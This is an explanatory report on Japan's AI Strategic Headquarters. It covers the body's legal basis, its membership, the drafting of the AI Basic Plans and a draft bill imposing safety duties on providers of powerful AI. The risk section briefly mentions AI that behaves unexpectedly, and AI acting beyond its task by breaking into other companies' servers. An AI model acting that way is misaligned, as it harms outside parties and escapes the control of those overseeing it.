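# Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters

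## What the headquarters is and who does its work

Japan's cabinet steers national policy on artificial intelligence through the AI Strategic Headquarters (*Jinkō chinō senryaku honbu*). The prime minister chairs it, and all other cabinet ministers are members. It was established on 1 September 2025, when the last parts of the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) took effect. Japanese officials usually call that law "the AI Act", a name that elsewhere means the European Union's much stricter regulation.

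The headquarters must draft the government's AI plan and coordinate the ministries' other work on AI. Cabinet ministers leave the drafting and most of the other work to a secretariat in the Cabinet Office (the ministry that serves the prime minister), senior officials from the other ministries and a panel of outside experts.

### Where it came from

According to the *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, a one-page summary on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, the government wanted a new law because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many citizens worried about the technology. The new law would promote innovation and reduce risk alongside existing laws, which would stay in force. Minoru Kiuchi (2025), then minister for science and technology, also listed the aim of strengthening the government's "command tower" (*shireitō*), meaning a central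 body with a view of the whole field, in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policy*, a set of slides from July.

Until then the government had taken advice from the AI Strategy Council, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Its members were company executives, university researchers and a lawyer, and its chair was Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. At the first meeting, Kishida ordered officials to speed up their work on AI so that it could be included in the economic guidelines due the next month, Jiji Press reported in *AI Strategy Council Holds First Meeting* (2023). According to the Cabinet Office's *14th AI Strategy Council: Summary of Proceedings* (2025), Kiuchi told members in June 2025 that the bill grew out of the interim report the council had produced that February.

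Officials also had their own forum. The Cabinet Office's *Inter-Ministry Meeting on Promoting AI Strategy (First Meeting)* (2024) lists bureau chiefs and other senior officials from the police, the competition and privacy regulators, and most ministries, with Kiuchi as chair. Much of the structure was therefore operating before the Act passed. The Act placed the whole cabinet above it and required the government to have a plan.

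### What the Act lets it do

Articles 19 to 28 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, briefly cover the headquarters. Article 19 sets up the headquarters under the cabinet, and Article 20 gives it two tasks. The first is to draft the AI Basic Plan and promote its implementation. The second is to plan and propose other important measures on AI and carry out "overall coordination".

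Under Articles 21 to 24, the prime minister chairs the headquarters. The deputy chairs are the Chief Cabinet Secretary, who runs the prime minister's office and speaks for the government, and the Minister for AI Strategy. All other ministers are members. The chair "directs and supervises" the headquarters' personnel, but these articles give the chair no new authority over the ministries. A prime minister who wants a ministry to change course has to rely on the office's existing authority and influence.

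Under Article 25, the headquarters may request documents, opinions, explanations and other help from government bodies, local governments and public corporations. This includes Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which studies and evaluates AI safety, because AISI is part of a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The headquarters may ask anyone else, such as an AI company, for cooperation only where it finds this "particularly necessary". Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. It contains no fines or licensing scheme, so the headquarters cannot punish a developer or keep a product off the market.

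The remaining articles assign the headquarters' business to the Cabinet Office, name the prime minister as the competent minister, and leave other details to a cabinet order.

Article 18 requires the prime minister to submit the headquarters' draft plan to the cabinet for a decision. Because the headquarters consists of the prime minister and all the ministers, the cabinet receives a text that its own members have just approved. Anyone who wants to change the plan has to do so at a lower level, before the ministers approve it.

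### The officials and experts underneath

The AI Strategy Promotion Council, the broadest of the headquarters' lower-level bodies, brings the ministries together. The ministers created it at their first meeting, through the AI Strategic Headquarters' *On Holding the AI Strategy Promotion Council* (2025). The Minister for AI Strategy chairs it, and two senior officials of the Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat serve as acting chair and vice-chair. The other 39 members are officials from ministries and agencies including the industry, defence and foreign ministries, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator.

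A more junior group meets under this council. Division heads and officials of similar rank attended its April 2026 session, according to the Cabinet Office's *Third Working-Level Meeting of the AI Strategy Promotion Council* (2026).

The expert panel discusses drafts before the ministers see them. Sixteen members attended its first meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (First Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). They included professors of engineering and law, partners from two large law firms, and executives from companies such as Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI. Akiko Murakami, AISI's director, is also a member. The panel elected Matsuo chair, and Kiuchi said many members had continued from the AI Strategy Council or a related study group. All five council members who attended in June 2025 were on the new panel in September.

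Some members' firms would gain from a plan that followed their advice, though that advice may well be right. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, told the first meeting that Japan had good reason to build models with a Japanese way of thinking. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the cloud company Sakura Internet, supported "sovereign AI", which a country develops and runs for itself. Among the other members, Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for an international AI partnership, wanted early protection for children and teenagers, and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo asked for open debate on military uses.

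The science, technology and innovation secretariat connects these bodies. Its head, Koichi Hamano, and Tetsuro Fukunaga, a director-general there, hold the two senior posts under the minister on the Promotion Council, those of acting chair and vice-chair. Both attended the headquarters' first meeting and sat with the expert panel a week later. An AI policy office within the secretariat does the specialised work, and its name is on the Cabinet Office's *The Current State of AI Policy* (2026), a slide deck for outside audiences.

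### One draft on its way to the cabinet

The first AI Basic Plan shows how a text moves through these layers. In September 2025 Kiuchi, by then Minister for AI Strategy, presented an early outline to the headquarters. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters (First Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025) records that the ministers approved every item that needed a decision, without changes. Most then described their own ministries' work in areas such as farm technology, construction robots and children's services. Seiichiro Murakami, the internal affairs minister, came closest to a challenge when he asked for a thorough study of other countries' strategies and for people with deep expertise to work on Japan's. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba closed by telling Kiuchi to start drafting along four lines.

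The outline then went to the expert panel. Ema wanted the word "trustworthy" in the outline's slogan about making Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, one of the panel's lawyers, asked for a bigger staff budget for AISI and for a mention of "world models", AI systems that represent how physical surroundings behave. Hamano promised at the end of the session that the secretariat would work on numerical targets, timing and priorities and bring back something more concrete.

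In December the headquarters approved the finished draft in a ten-minute meeting, again without changes. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025) records Yoshimasa Hayashi, the new internal affairs minister, thanking "the experts and the secretariat" for putting the plan together so quickly. Hayashi still quoted the slogan without Ema's extra word, though he spoke of trustworthy AI elsewhere. The plan then needed only the cabinet decision under Article 18.

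The headquarters' meetings are more or less a rubber stamp, but ministers also have influence outside them. Their officials sit on the Promotion Council and can object there, and a dispute between ministries would more likely surface there than in front of the prime minister. Hayashi pointed to several of his ministry's projects in the text. The ministries clearly shape the plan, but the record contains much less evidence of ministers choosing between competing options when they meet as the headquarters.

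### The ministers in charge

Three people have held the AI strategy post in little more than a year. Kiuchi was the first, under Ishiba. Sanae Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October 2025, and Kimi Onoda held the post by early November (Cabinet Office, *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Second Meeting): Summary of Proceedings*, 2025). Toshiharu Furukawa replaced Onoda in the reshuffle of 17 September 2026. Takaichi announced the change and said that Onoda would concentrate on economic security and on policy towards foreign residents (Prime Minister's Office, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Takaichi*, 2026).

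Furukawa is a surgeon and lawyer who has sat in the upper house since 2007, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *What Kind of Person Is Digital Minister Toshiharu Furukawa?* (2026). His main title is Digital Minister. Takaichi argued that nobody can discuss digital reform of government without AI, so she gave him both AI strategy and a new post for "AI and digital reform promotion". He is also responsible for science and technology, space, the oceans, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the content industry. Kiuchi had a similarly long list of responsibilities, including economic security and space. None of the three has been responsible for AI alone, which makes the permanent staff more important.

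### The Reform Council

Furukawa's extra title comes from a second ministerial body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. The government decided in July 2026 to form it from a Kishida-era digital reform council, and the cabinet formally set it up on 20 October. Jiji Press's *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) described its purpose as a drastic overhaul of the legal frameworks for AI.

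Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reviewed the cabinet decision in *Government Sets Up AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council*, written for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, Minoru Kihara, and Furukawa co-chair the Reform Council, on which the prime minister has no seat. Eight people fill its thirteen ministerial seats because ministers hold several portfolios, and Furukawa occupies three of them. Ten outside experts sit alongside the ministers. The council's remit is to revise regulations and operating rules, consider what AI and digital infrastructure the country needs, and put AI into use. The Digital Agency leads its secretariat, rather than the Cabinet Office.

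The two bodies also differ in their legal basis. The headquarters was established by statute, so the Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to amend the Act to abolish it. A cabinet decision created the Reform Council and, in a single sentence, abolished its predecessor.

Many of the same people serve in both structures. Kihara and Furukawa, the Reform Council's two chairs, are also the headquarters' two deputy chairs. Matsuo and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony are expert members of both structures.

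The overlap in work is harder to judge because it differs by task. The headquarters remains responsible for the AI Basic Plan, since the Act requires it to draft the plan and any changes. The Reform Council's opening discussion paper is consistent with this, as its findings are meant to feed into the plan's next revision (Akinai, *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council Holds First Meeting*, 2026). Responsibility for reviewing the AI Promotion Act is less clear. Takaichi promised a review at a headquarters meeting in July (Prime Minister's Office, *AI Strategic Headquarters*, 2026), but in October Kihara told Furukawa at the Reform Council to carry it out (Prime Minister's Office, *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council*, 2026). At the same meeting, Furukawa said that a new working group under the headquarters' expert panel would handle the review.

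The headquarters has lost more of its role in reforming other regulations than in any other area. Ishiba made this reform part of the headquarters' first assignment, and Takaichi raised it there again in July 2026, but the Reform Council now leads it. On 7 December the council compiled an interim report that calls for reform principles to guide every ministry, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026). The government will also examine more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see where AI could replace in-person or visual checks, and plans to present its approach by March 2027. This looks very much like the "overall coordination" that Article 20 gives the headquarters. However, the older digital reform council already handled some of this work, so the headquarters never had sole charge of it.

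At least one of the Reform Council's experts thinks the lines of command are unclear. Makiko Nakamuro, a Keio University professor who had served on the government's regulatory reform council, raised the point at the first meeting, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Minutes of AI Reform Council's First Meeting Reveal Remarks of Nine Experts* (2026). She described "contradictory decision-making" over AI in robots and vehicles, with one ministry championing investment while companies could not get permission for trials. She said the government should make clear which ministry is in charge when several share a subject. Kihara divided the work among four ministers that day. Furukawa got the reform principles, the Act and AISI, and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, got the spread of AI through business. Furukawa and the regulatory reform minister, Hiroshi Nakatsuka, were jointly assigned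 Nakamuro's subject, changing the rules that stand in the way. Justice Minister Takashi Yamashita was to help them recheck older rules that assume paper or a human inspector.

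## How the AI Basic Plan is drafted and what prime ministers have asked for

The AI Basic Plan, the headquarters' main product, sets out the government's general approach to AI and lists the measures that each ministry will take. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. The first plan's stated aim was to get Japan to use AI. The second has nearly the same structure but a more ambitious aim, which is to rebuild government and industry around AI.

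### From instruction to cabinet decision

Article 18 of the AI Promotion Act covers only the final stages of the process, from the headquarters' draft to the cabinet decision and publication. Later changes to the plan go through the same steps. The earlier stages are a matter of practice. The prime minister tells the Minister for AI Strategy what the plan should contain, the ministries propose measures, the expert panel discusses the text, and the secretariat invites public comment.

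| Step | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's instruction | 12 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| Expert panel | 19 September, 4 November, 5 December | 9 April, 26 June and one session in between |
| Public comment | 21–27 November, on an outline | 19–23 June, on a full draft |
| Headquarters' approval | 19 December | 10 July 2026 |
| Cabinet decision | 23 December | 14 July |

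At the headquarters' other two meetings, ministers considered drafts: the *AI Basic Plan Outline (Draft)* (2025) at the second and the *AI Basic Plan (Preliminary Draft)* (2026) at the fourth. The fifth meeting, which approved the second plan, is the latest on record.

### Fourteen weeks for the first plan

Ishiba started work on the plan at the headquarters' first meeting, which lasted 20 minutes. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, Kiuchi asked the other ministries for "active proposals" and promised to review the plan at least once a year. Ishiba left office the next month, so Takaichi and Onoda took over a half-finished plan.

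On 4 November, eight ministries and government offices presented their current and proposed measures to the expert panel. The Digital Agency, for example, would extend Gennai, its generative AI platform for officials, to other ministries, and the internal affairs ministry would supply Japanese-language data for training AI. Both ideas are in the headquarters' *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2025), the text that ministers approved in December. Its longest chapter lists such measures and the ministries responsible for each. Few of these measures have a deadline, and none has a budget.

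Some of these measures are older than the headquarters. The first plan called for an early bill to let AI developers use more personal data without asking each person's consent. The privacy regulator had published the proposal in March 2025, as its officials told the panel in December (Cabinet Office, *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings*, 2025). By the time of the second plan, the government had a bill, and the plan's entry covered the detailed rules that would follow if it passed. In cases like this, the plan mostly records work that a ministry or regulator would be doing anyway.

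The experts had some influence on the wording. Harayama asked in November for the list of risks to cover dependence on AI and its psychological effects, and "excessive dependence" appears in the December text. She and Ema disliked the phrase "counteroffensive" (*hanten kōsei*), which Ishiba had used in his instruction. Ema thought foreign readers could misunderstand it, and Harayama thought it made Japan sound like a country trying to catch up. The phrase stayed in a heading, and Takaichi repeated it when the headquarters approved the plan.

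The public had a week to comment, only on the outline, and sent 603 comments about the plan. On 5 December the panel left the final wording to its chair, Matsuo. Officials then held a second round of public comment on the separate guidelines for AI developers and users, but did not announce one for the full text of the plan.

### What Ishiba and Takaichi asked for

Ishiba wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. His instruction had four parts, which became the plan's four pillars:

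- use AI, starting with the government itself, and change rules in advance to allow for it;
- create AI in Japan, along with the data centres, power supply and networks that it needs;
- make AI more trustworthy, through research, guidelines and international rules;
- work alongside AI, by adapting jobs, industries and institutions.

The first two pillars depend on each other. Ishiba argued that using AI on real problems would improve it and so lead to more development in Japan. The first plan applies this idea to a country that had fallen behind even smaller economies in AI investment but has a broad industrial base and good data from factories, hospitals and laboratories. Japan's best chance was therefore to build reliable AI for specific industries.

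Takaichi kept the pillars and the slogan but gave more weight to investment and national strength. In December 2025 she called spending on trustworthy AI "crisis-management investment", her term for public and private investment that protects the country against risks and should also produce growth. She told ministers to give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai from May 2026 and to develop a Japanese general-purpose model for robots.

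By July her theme was "Japan AX" (AI transformation). The Prime Minister's Office quotes her promising to remake administration, industry and daily life, starting with administration. The two main tools are vertical AI, built for a single sector, and physical AI, which acts through robots and vehicles. One example of vertical AI in the Cabinet Office's slides is a corporate lending system that MUFG Bank and Sakana AI are testing on real cases. It organises information, runs financial simulations and drafts loan approval documents.

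At a meeting with physical AI companies on 12 November 2026, Takaichi said that by 2040 she wants Japan to have around 10 million AI robots in use and to win a physical AI market worth 20 trillion yen, more than 30% of the world total (Prime Minister's Office, *Exchange of Views with Physical AI Companies*, 2026). Both targets belong to her growth strategy, which covers 17 fields, and neither is in the AI Basic Plan.

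### The money

The best-known figure is more than 1 trillion yen for AI measures, which Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025) reported on the day the headquarters approved the first plan. Takaichi gave the figure in a speech, and it is not in the plan. She said the government would invest that much "for the time being" (*tōmen*) but gave no end date, so the yearly amount is unknown. She also mentioned over 400 billion yen for AI in that autumn's economic package, without saying whether the larger sum included it. Fukuoka had told the panel in November that the outline lacked both an amount and a period for investment, and the finished plan included neither.

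A footnote in the second plan, the headquarters' *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026), forecasts investment up to fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for the semiconductors that physical AI relies on. The total is just over 100 trillion yen, two-thirds of it for chips. The forecasts combine public and private investment without a breakdown, so they give little indication of how much the government itself will spend.

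Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor on the panel, called the investment very large but doubted it would go far. In fields such as self-driving cars, a single company can need several trillion yen over ten years, so Kawahara thought Japan could do little more than "sow seeds" and see which ones grew. The companies that met Takaichi in November asked for support lasting several years. She told Kiuchi to set out what the state would provide and how much it would cost, in a form companies could rely on. This had still not been done almost a year after the trillion-yen promise.

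### How the second plan differs

Takaichi commissioned the second plan at the same meeting that approved the first. She asked for investment targets, regulatory reform, training, a data strategy and an investment roadmap by summer 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Towards Revising the AI Basic Plan* (2026), a discussion paper for the April panel, matches these and related topics to five working groups. The detailed discussion took place in these groups rather than among ministers, and they had already held about 18 meetings in February and March.

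The second plan kept much of the first, including the four pillars, the slogan, the stress on trustworthy AI and the lists of measures by ministry. The largest change was more attention to agentic AI, systems that plan, carry out and correct their own work towards a goal. The first plan mentioned AI agents as a new development. In the second, they are the main reason for redesigning how organisations work and a source of new worries about jobs and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

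The first plan included AX as one measure for companies, explained in a footnote, and the second extended it to every kind of organisation. The second plan also made vertical AI, which the first did not mention by name, a priority alongside physical AI. Officials expect vertical AI to collect data and unwritten know-how from workplaces first, and robots to use them later. The government will write a strategy for each chosen sector and concentrate public and private money there. Takaichi named three groups of sectors: those that make industry more competitive, those short of workers, and strategic ones such as defence and cybersecurity.

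The second plan also introduced "open AI sovereignty", under which Japan would work with friendly countries but avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company, especially in government, defence and critical infrastructure. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had promoted the term in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a month before the draft appeared. Few people on the panel thought sovereignty meant making everything in Japan. Ito of Sakana AI argued that if an organisation can switch between many models, nobody has much reason to cut off its access to one of them. Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, considered full self-sufficiency unrealistic and wanted the government to decide which parts Japan must control.

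A fourth principle, "challenge and learning", was added to the existing three, which concern balancing innovation with risk, responding quickly, and linking domestic with foreign policy. Under this principle, organisations should try things without waiting for a perfect answer or a precedent.

Other measures that continue from one plan to the next include a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, more data centres, AI for drug discovery and scientific research, grants to help small firms adopt AI, and retraining for workers. In the second plan, the government also promises to revise the guidelines on generative AI in schools and to provide more public advice desks for people harmed by AI.

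### Five days for public comment

The secretariat published the second draft on Friday 19 June 2026 and took comments until the following Tuesday. On the last day, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation whose members include many internet companies, objected that the period was far too short for a plan with such wide effects. Its *Opinion on the AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026) accepted that the law did not require a consultation, but asked for about a month. The federation said it had already made a similar complaint about the guidelines.

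About 9,000 comments arrived, and the expert panel met to discuss the results three days after the deadline. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them and asked the government to find ways to stop this, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Sixth Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2026). Even if half were spam, three days is very little time for a small office to read the rest. The panel again left the final text to Matsuo. The headquarters approved it two weeks later, and MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported the cabinet's decision on 14 July.

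The federation questioned the June draft's Japanese term for agentic AI, roughly "autonomously acting AI". The July version uses a different term, although others may have raised the same point. The federation also asked for procurement rules that would help start-ups, but this had no visible effect on the relevant sentence.

A more important change affected the government's own organisation. The June draft put the existing digital reform council at the centre of a review of laws and guidelines. Under the July text, the government would reorganise that council, which later became the Reform Council, and have it work alongside the headquarters. Businesses and citizens could not comment on that decision as part of the plan.

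Both plans commit the government to revising them every year "for the time being" because AI and its uses change so fast. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the early rewrite to rapid advances in AI and noted that the draft reflected concern about cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Onoda told the panel that both the technology and the international situation were changing far faster than expected.

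This is a good reason to revise the plan often but a poor reason to limit public consultation to five days. Takaichi had asked for the new plan by summer, and a month of public comment would have delayed it only to about the middle of August. The invited experts in the working groups had two months for their discussions, but the government cut short the time for public comment.

### Measures of success

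The panel argued about numerical targets from the start. In November 2025 Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, wanted specific ones, such as making 90% of official working documents readable by AI within two years. Ema feared that targets for AI use would lead organisations to adopt it for show, and preferred to count useful examples that others could copy. Fukuoka supported indicators for tracking progress but did not want fixed targets, which could lead to arguments about blame. In reply, Tetsuro Fukunaga, a secretariat official, promised to aim for balanced targets after looking at other countries' indicators.

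A month later the discussion was more cautious. Fukuoka thought figures without a sound basis would damage trust in the policy, and Matsuo also advised against rushing. The first plan therefore says only that the government will set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them. Its main numerical commitment is to roughly double AISI's staff.

Waiting for better indicators was reasonable in December but is harder to defend in the second plan, which repeats the same sentence about benchmarks. Murakami of AISI had asked again in April for a set of linked goals and indicators (Cabinet Office, *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Fourth Meeting): Summary of Proceedings*, 2026). In June, Fukuoka requested a session to check progress before the next revision, and Matsuo said a working group would spend the summer on how to show progress with AX. By then the government had replaced its first plan without agreed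 measures of whether that plan had worked.

### How much Japan uses AI

Existing surveys give a rough starting point, though their results differ. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides include both a 2024 survey by the internal affairs ministry and Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

| | People who have used generative AI (2024) | Companies using it for work (2024) | Share of population using it (Microsoft, early 2026) |
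|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.7% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| United States | 68.8% | 90.6% | 31.3% |
| China | 81.2% | 95.8% | 16.4% |

Japan is far behind China in the ministry's survey but ahead of it in Microsoft's figures, so any ranking depends heavily on the method. Microsoft placed Japan 48th in the world but third for growth since the first half of 2025. The slides' headline uses a 2023 figure, 9.1% of individuals, which is much lower than the newer one printed beside it. The two are not strictly comparable, because the slides describe the older figure as current users and the newer one as people who have ever used the technology.

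About 40% of the survey's non-users saw no need for generative AI in their life or work, and 39% did not know how to use it. This supports the plan's emphasis on getting people to try AI, but these figures are averages, and use differs widely between groups. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a panel member who studies the information society, warned in April that gaps in use by income, education and region were growing.

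The government has adopted AI faster than the public has. According to the second plan, 180,000 officials are now part of the Gennai programme, well above the 100,000 that Takaichi asked for. That number measures how widely the ministries have introduced the tool, not how often officials use it or whether it saves them time. The Digital Agency can at least measure how often they use it, because it keeps usage logs and can see how staff of different ranks use the system.

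## How the government deals with AI risk

Japan handles most harm from AI under laws that predate the AI Promotion Act. The Act added voluntary guidelines and official inquiries, and companies can ignore both without penalty. But in November 2026 a working group under the expert panel outlined a bill that would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm.

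### Older laws come first

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party favoured this light approach well before the Act. Its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) recommended relying mainly on voluntary action by companies, with official guidance and as few new legal duties as possible. The party expected safer AI to encourage more people to use and develop it.

The AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI rules took a similar approach in February 2025, after hearing from 15 researchers, companies and others. Their *Interim Report: Summary* (2025) proposed regulating AI in essential services through each industry's own laws. For everything else, it proposed guidelines, inquiries and advice, which became Articles 13 and 16 of the Act. It also advised the government to keep studying legal measures against future risks after putting these proposals in place.

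Most day-to-day work on AI harm stays with the police and individual ministries. The Cabinet Office's record of the headquarters' December 2025 meeting includes two examples, neither of which needed the headquarters to start it. Jiro Akama, the minister overseeing the police, said that people had misused AI to write malicious programs and that the police were dealing with such cases under the law. Hitoshi Kikawada, the minister for children's policy, said that a working group on young people's internet use was looking at sexual deepfakes of children.

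The government is also reconsidering how older laws apply to AI. A government panel began discussing AI liability in November 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

### Guidelines under Article 13

The Act's mildest tool is a set of guidelines on the "appropriate" research, development and use of AI. Article 13 requires "the national government" to write them in line with international norms and does not mention the headquarters. But it was as the headquarters that ministers met on 19 December 2025 and approved both the guidelines and the first AI Basic Plan without changes. The international model for the guidelines was the Hiroshima AI Process, as the February 2025 report had recommended.

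Article 3 of the Act lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers of misusing AI, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use it.

Businesses have a duty to cooperate under Article 7 of the Act, while universities and research institutes are only expected to "endeavor" to cooperate. Citizens should try to learn about AI and to cooperate.

Companies also have older guidelines, the *AI Guidelines for Business* from the internal affairs and industry ministries. Experts have been revising the section on risk since August 2026. They began with a list of risks and had moved on to a draft classification by their third meeting in October, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Working Group Reviewing AI Risks Moves to Draft Classification* (2026). AISI's host agency published a summary of that meeting but withheld the officials' papers from all three meetings,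 so companies outside the group can't easily tell what changes to expect.

### Inquiries and advice under Article 16

Article 16 is somewhat stronger, because it lets officials look into particular cases. The government collects information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which someone has harmed citizens' rights or interests by using or developing AI improperly, and considers how to respond. It can then give the company concerned guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". No other provision of the Act extends that phrase to include giving orders.

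In November 2026, the drafters of the new bill recorded that some companies had not cooperated with an inquiry under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Outline for AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Defying Reports or Orders* (2026). The drafters did not name the companies or say what the inquiry was about.

An inquiry of this kind depends on information that often only the company has, such as how people misused its model and which safeguards failed. If the company refuses to answer, officials have little to analyse and cannot give very specific advice. They can ask again, but they cannot punish the refusal. The system therefore burdens companies that cooperate more than those that refuse, because cooperating takes time and may require a company to disclose its own mistakes.

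Some of the experts now working on the bill had already criticised Article 16 at their first meeting on 28 October. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026) reports their comments without names. One thought voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to make certain disclosures compulsory. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes harm has already happened, so it is unclear whether officials could ask for a report when harm is only likely. There was also concern that industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, leaving its development and testing without rules.

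### The AI Safety Institute

AISI, founded in 2024, provides technical expertise. However, the Act does not mention it and gives it no powers over developers.

Takaichi has mainly tried to expand the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In December 2025 she told Onoda and Akazawa to aim for 200 staff, which she said was on a par with the British institute, and to recruit them from every ministry, industry and universities. One of the working groups preparing the second AI Basic Plan discussed AISI three times between 18 February and 30 March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's April discussion paper. In July Takaichi again promised to strengthen the institute's functions and organisation.

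More staff would let AISI test more models more thoroughly, but the Act would still not oblige companies to share unreleased models or internal test results. Britain is a useful comparison for AISI's size, but the Japanese government also has to decide what AISI may ask for and what happens if a company refuses.

### How the government began revising the Act

At the same July meeting, Takaichi promised to review the Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She mentioned the misuse of such AI in cyberattacks as a new risk. The Act already requires the government to review how the law is working and to act on the results if necessary, so she did not need new authority to begin.

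The detailed work went to a seven-member legal working group under the expert panel. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. Four other members are also on the Cabinet Office's November 2025 list of the expert panel: the law professor Naoto Ikugai, the lawyer Jun Okada, ABEJA's Yosuke Okada, and Miho Naganuma, who works for NEC and represents the business federation Keidanren on the working group. The last two members are the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo.

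In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikugai and two other lawyers gave a Liberal Democratic Party project team their *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*, which said that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards legal rules for the most advanced models. The following year the government passed a law without such rules, and it is now asking three of the five lawyers to help add them.

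The working group produced the outline of a bill 30 days after its first meeting. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the discussion on 28 October by saying that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer enough. The Liberal Democratic Party had made a similar argument in its May white paper, in a section heading that called for a move from "strict or lax regulation" to "designing trust".

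On 11 November the Cabinet Office's secretariat presented a first draft, and the working group heard from six companies. A fuller outline followed on 18 November, and members considered it in writing. On 27 November the group met again and outlined the bill. The headquarters has no recorded meeting since July, when Takaichi gave the general direction. Officials and outside experts have since made most of the detailed choices.

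### What the drafts would require

In the first draft, officials divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into a few specific ones and all others. They saw a strong need for new legal duties only where a high-performance system posed one of the specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

The specific risks are those that have become more prominent since the Act passed. They include the use of AI in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption.

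Under the 18 November outline, the law would cover five things:

1. Providers would have to take measures to keep their AI safe from these risks.
2. They would have to report serious harm, and the government could also demand information from them.
3. The government could recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them.
4. Companies that broke the reporting rules or disobeyed an order would face penalties.
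5. AISI would have a larger role.

The earlier draft had only a general duty to report and did not list AISI in the law's contents. Including AISI could finally give it a legal role, but the outline leaves open how large that role would be. It is therefore unclear whether AISI could insist on testing a model before release, which would be the most direct way to achieve what Takaichi asked for in July.

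The safety duty would require providers to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or how to make biological weapons, according to a Kyodo News report summarized in IT Home's *Japan Plans to Amend Its AI Law* (2026). Providers would also have to prevent their AI from doing things outside its task, such as breaking into another company's servers. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) also described a duty to prevent cyberattacks, and said the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

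The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that poor safeguards alone would not be a criminal offence. Officials would first have to notice the problem and recommend changes. If the provider ignored the recommendation, officials could issue an order, and only disobeying that order would lead to a penalty, according to Kyodo. Breaching the reporting duty would carry separate penalties.

The lack of direct penalties gives companies a chance to correct mistakes and avoids punishing them for failing to meet a vague standard. But the safety duty will be only as strong as the government's ability to spot weak safeguards, and a report after serious harm comes too late to prevent it. AISI's skills and access to models therefore matter much more than they would in a system with direct penalties, and AISI's expansion should be part of the same decision.

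*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at a fine of 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals. It gives no source for these figures, which remain unconfirmed. The 18 November outline does not specify the types or amounts of penalties.

### Which companies the bill would cover

The government plans to select providers by the performance of their AI and by how widely people in Japan use it. The working group wanted to cover only systems that could play a central part in serious harm, and suggested leaving out those built for a narrow, low-risk purpose. Foreign services would be treated like Japanese ones once enough people in Japan used them. The thresholds for performance and use don't have numbers yet.

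Officials gave the working group the European and American rules for comparison. Both use the amount of computation that goes into a model:

| | Threshold (computing operations) | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California and similar US state laws | 10²⁶ | $1 million |
| Japan (18 November outline) | not yet set | not yet set |

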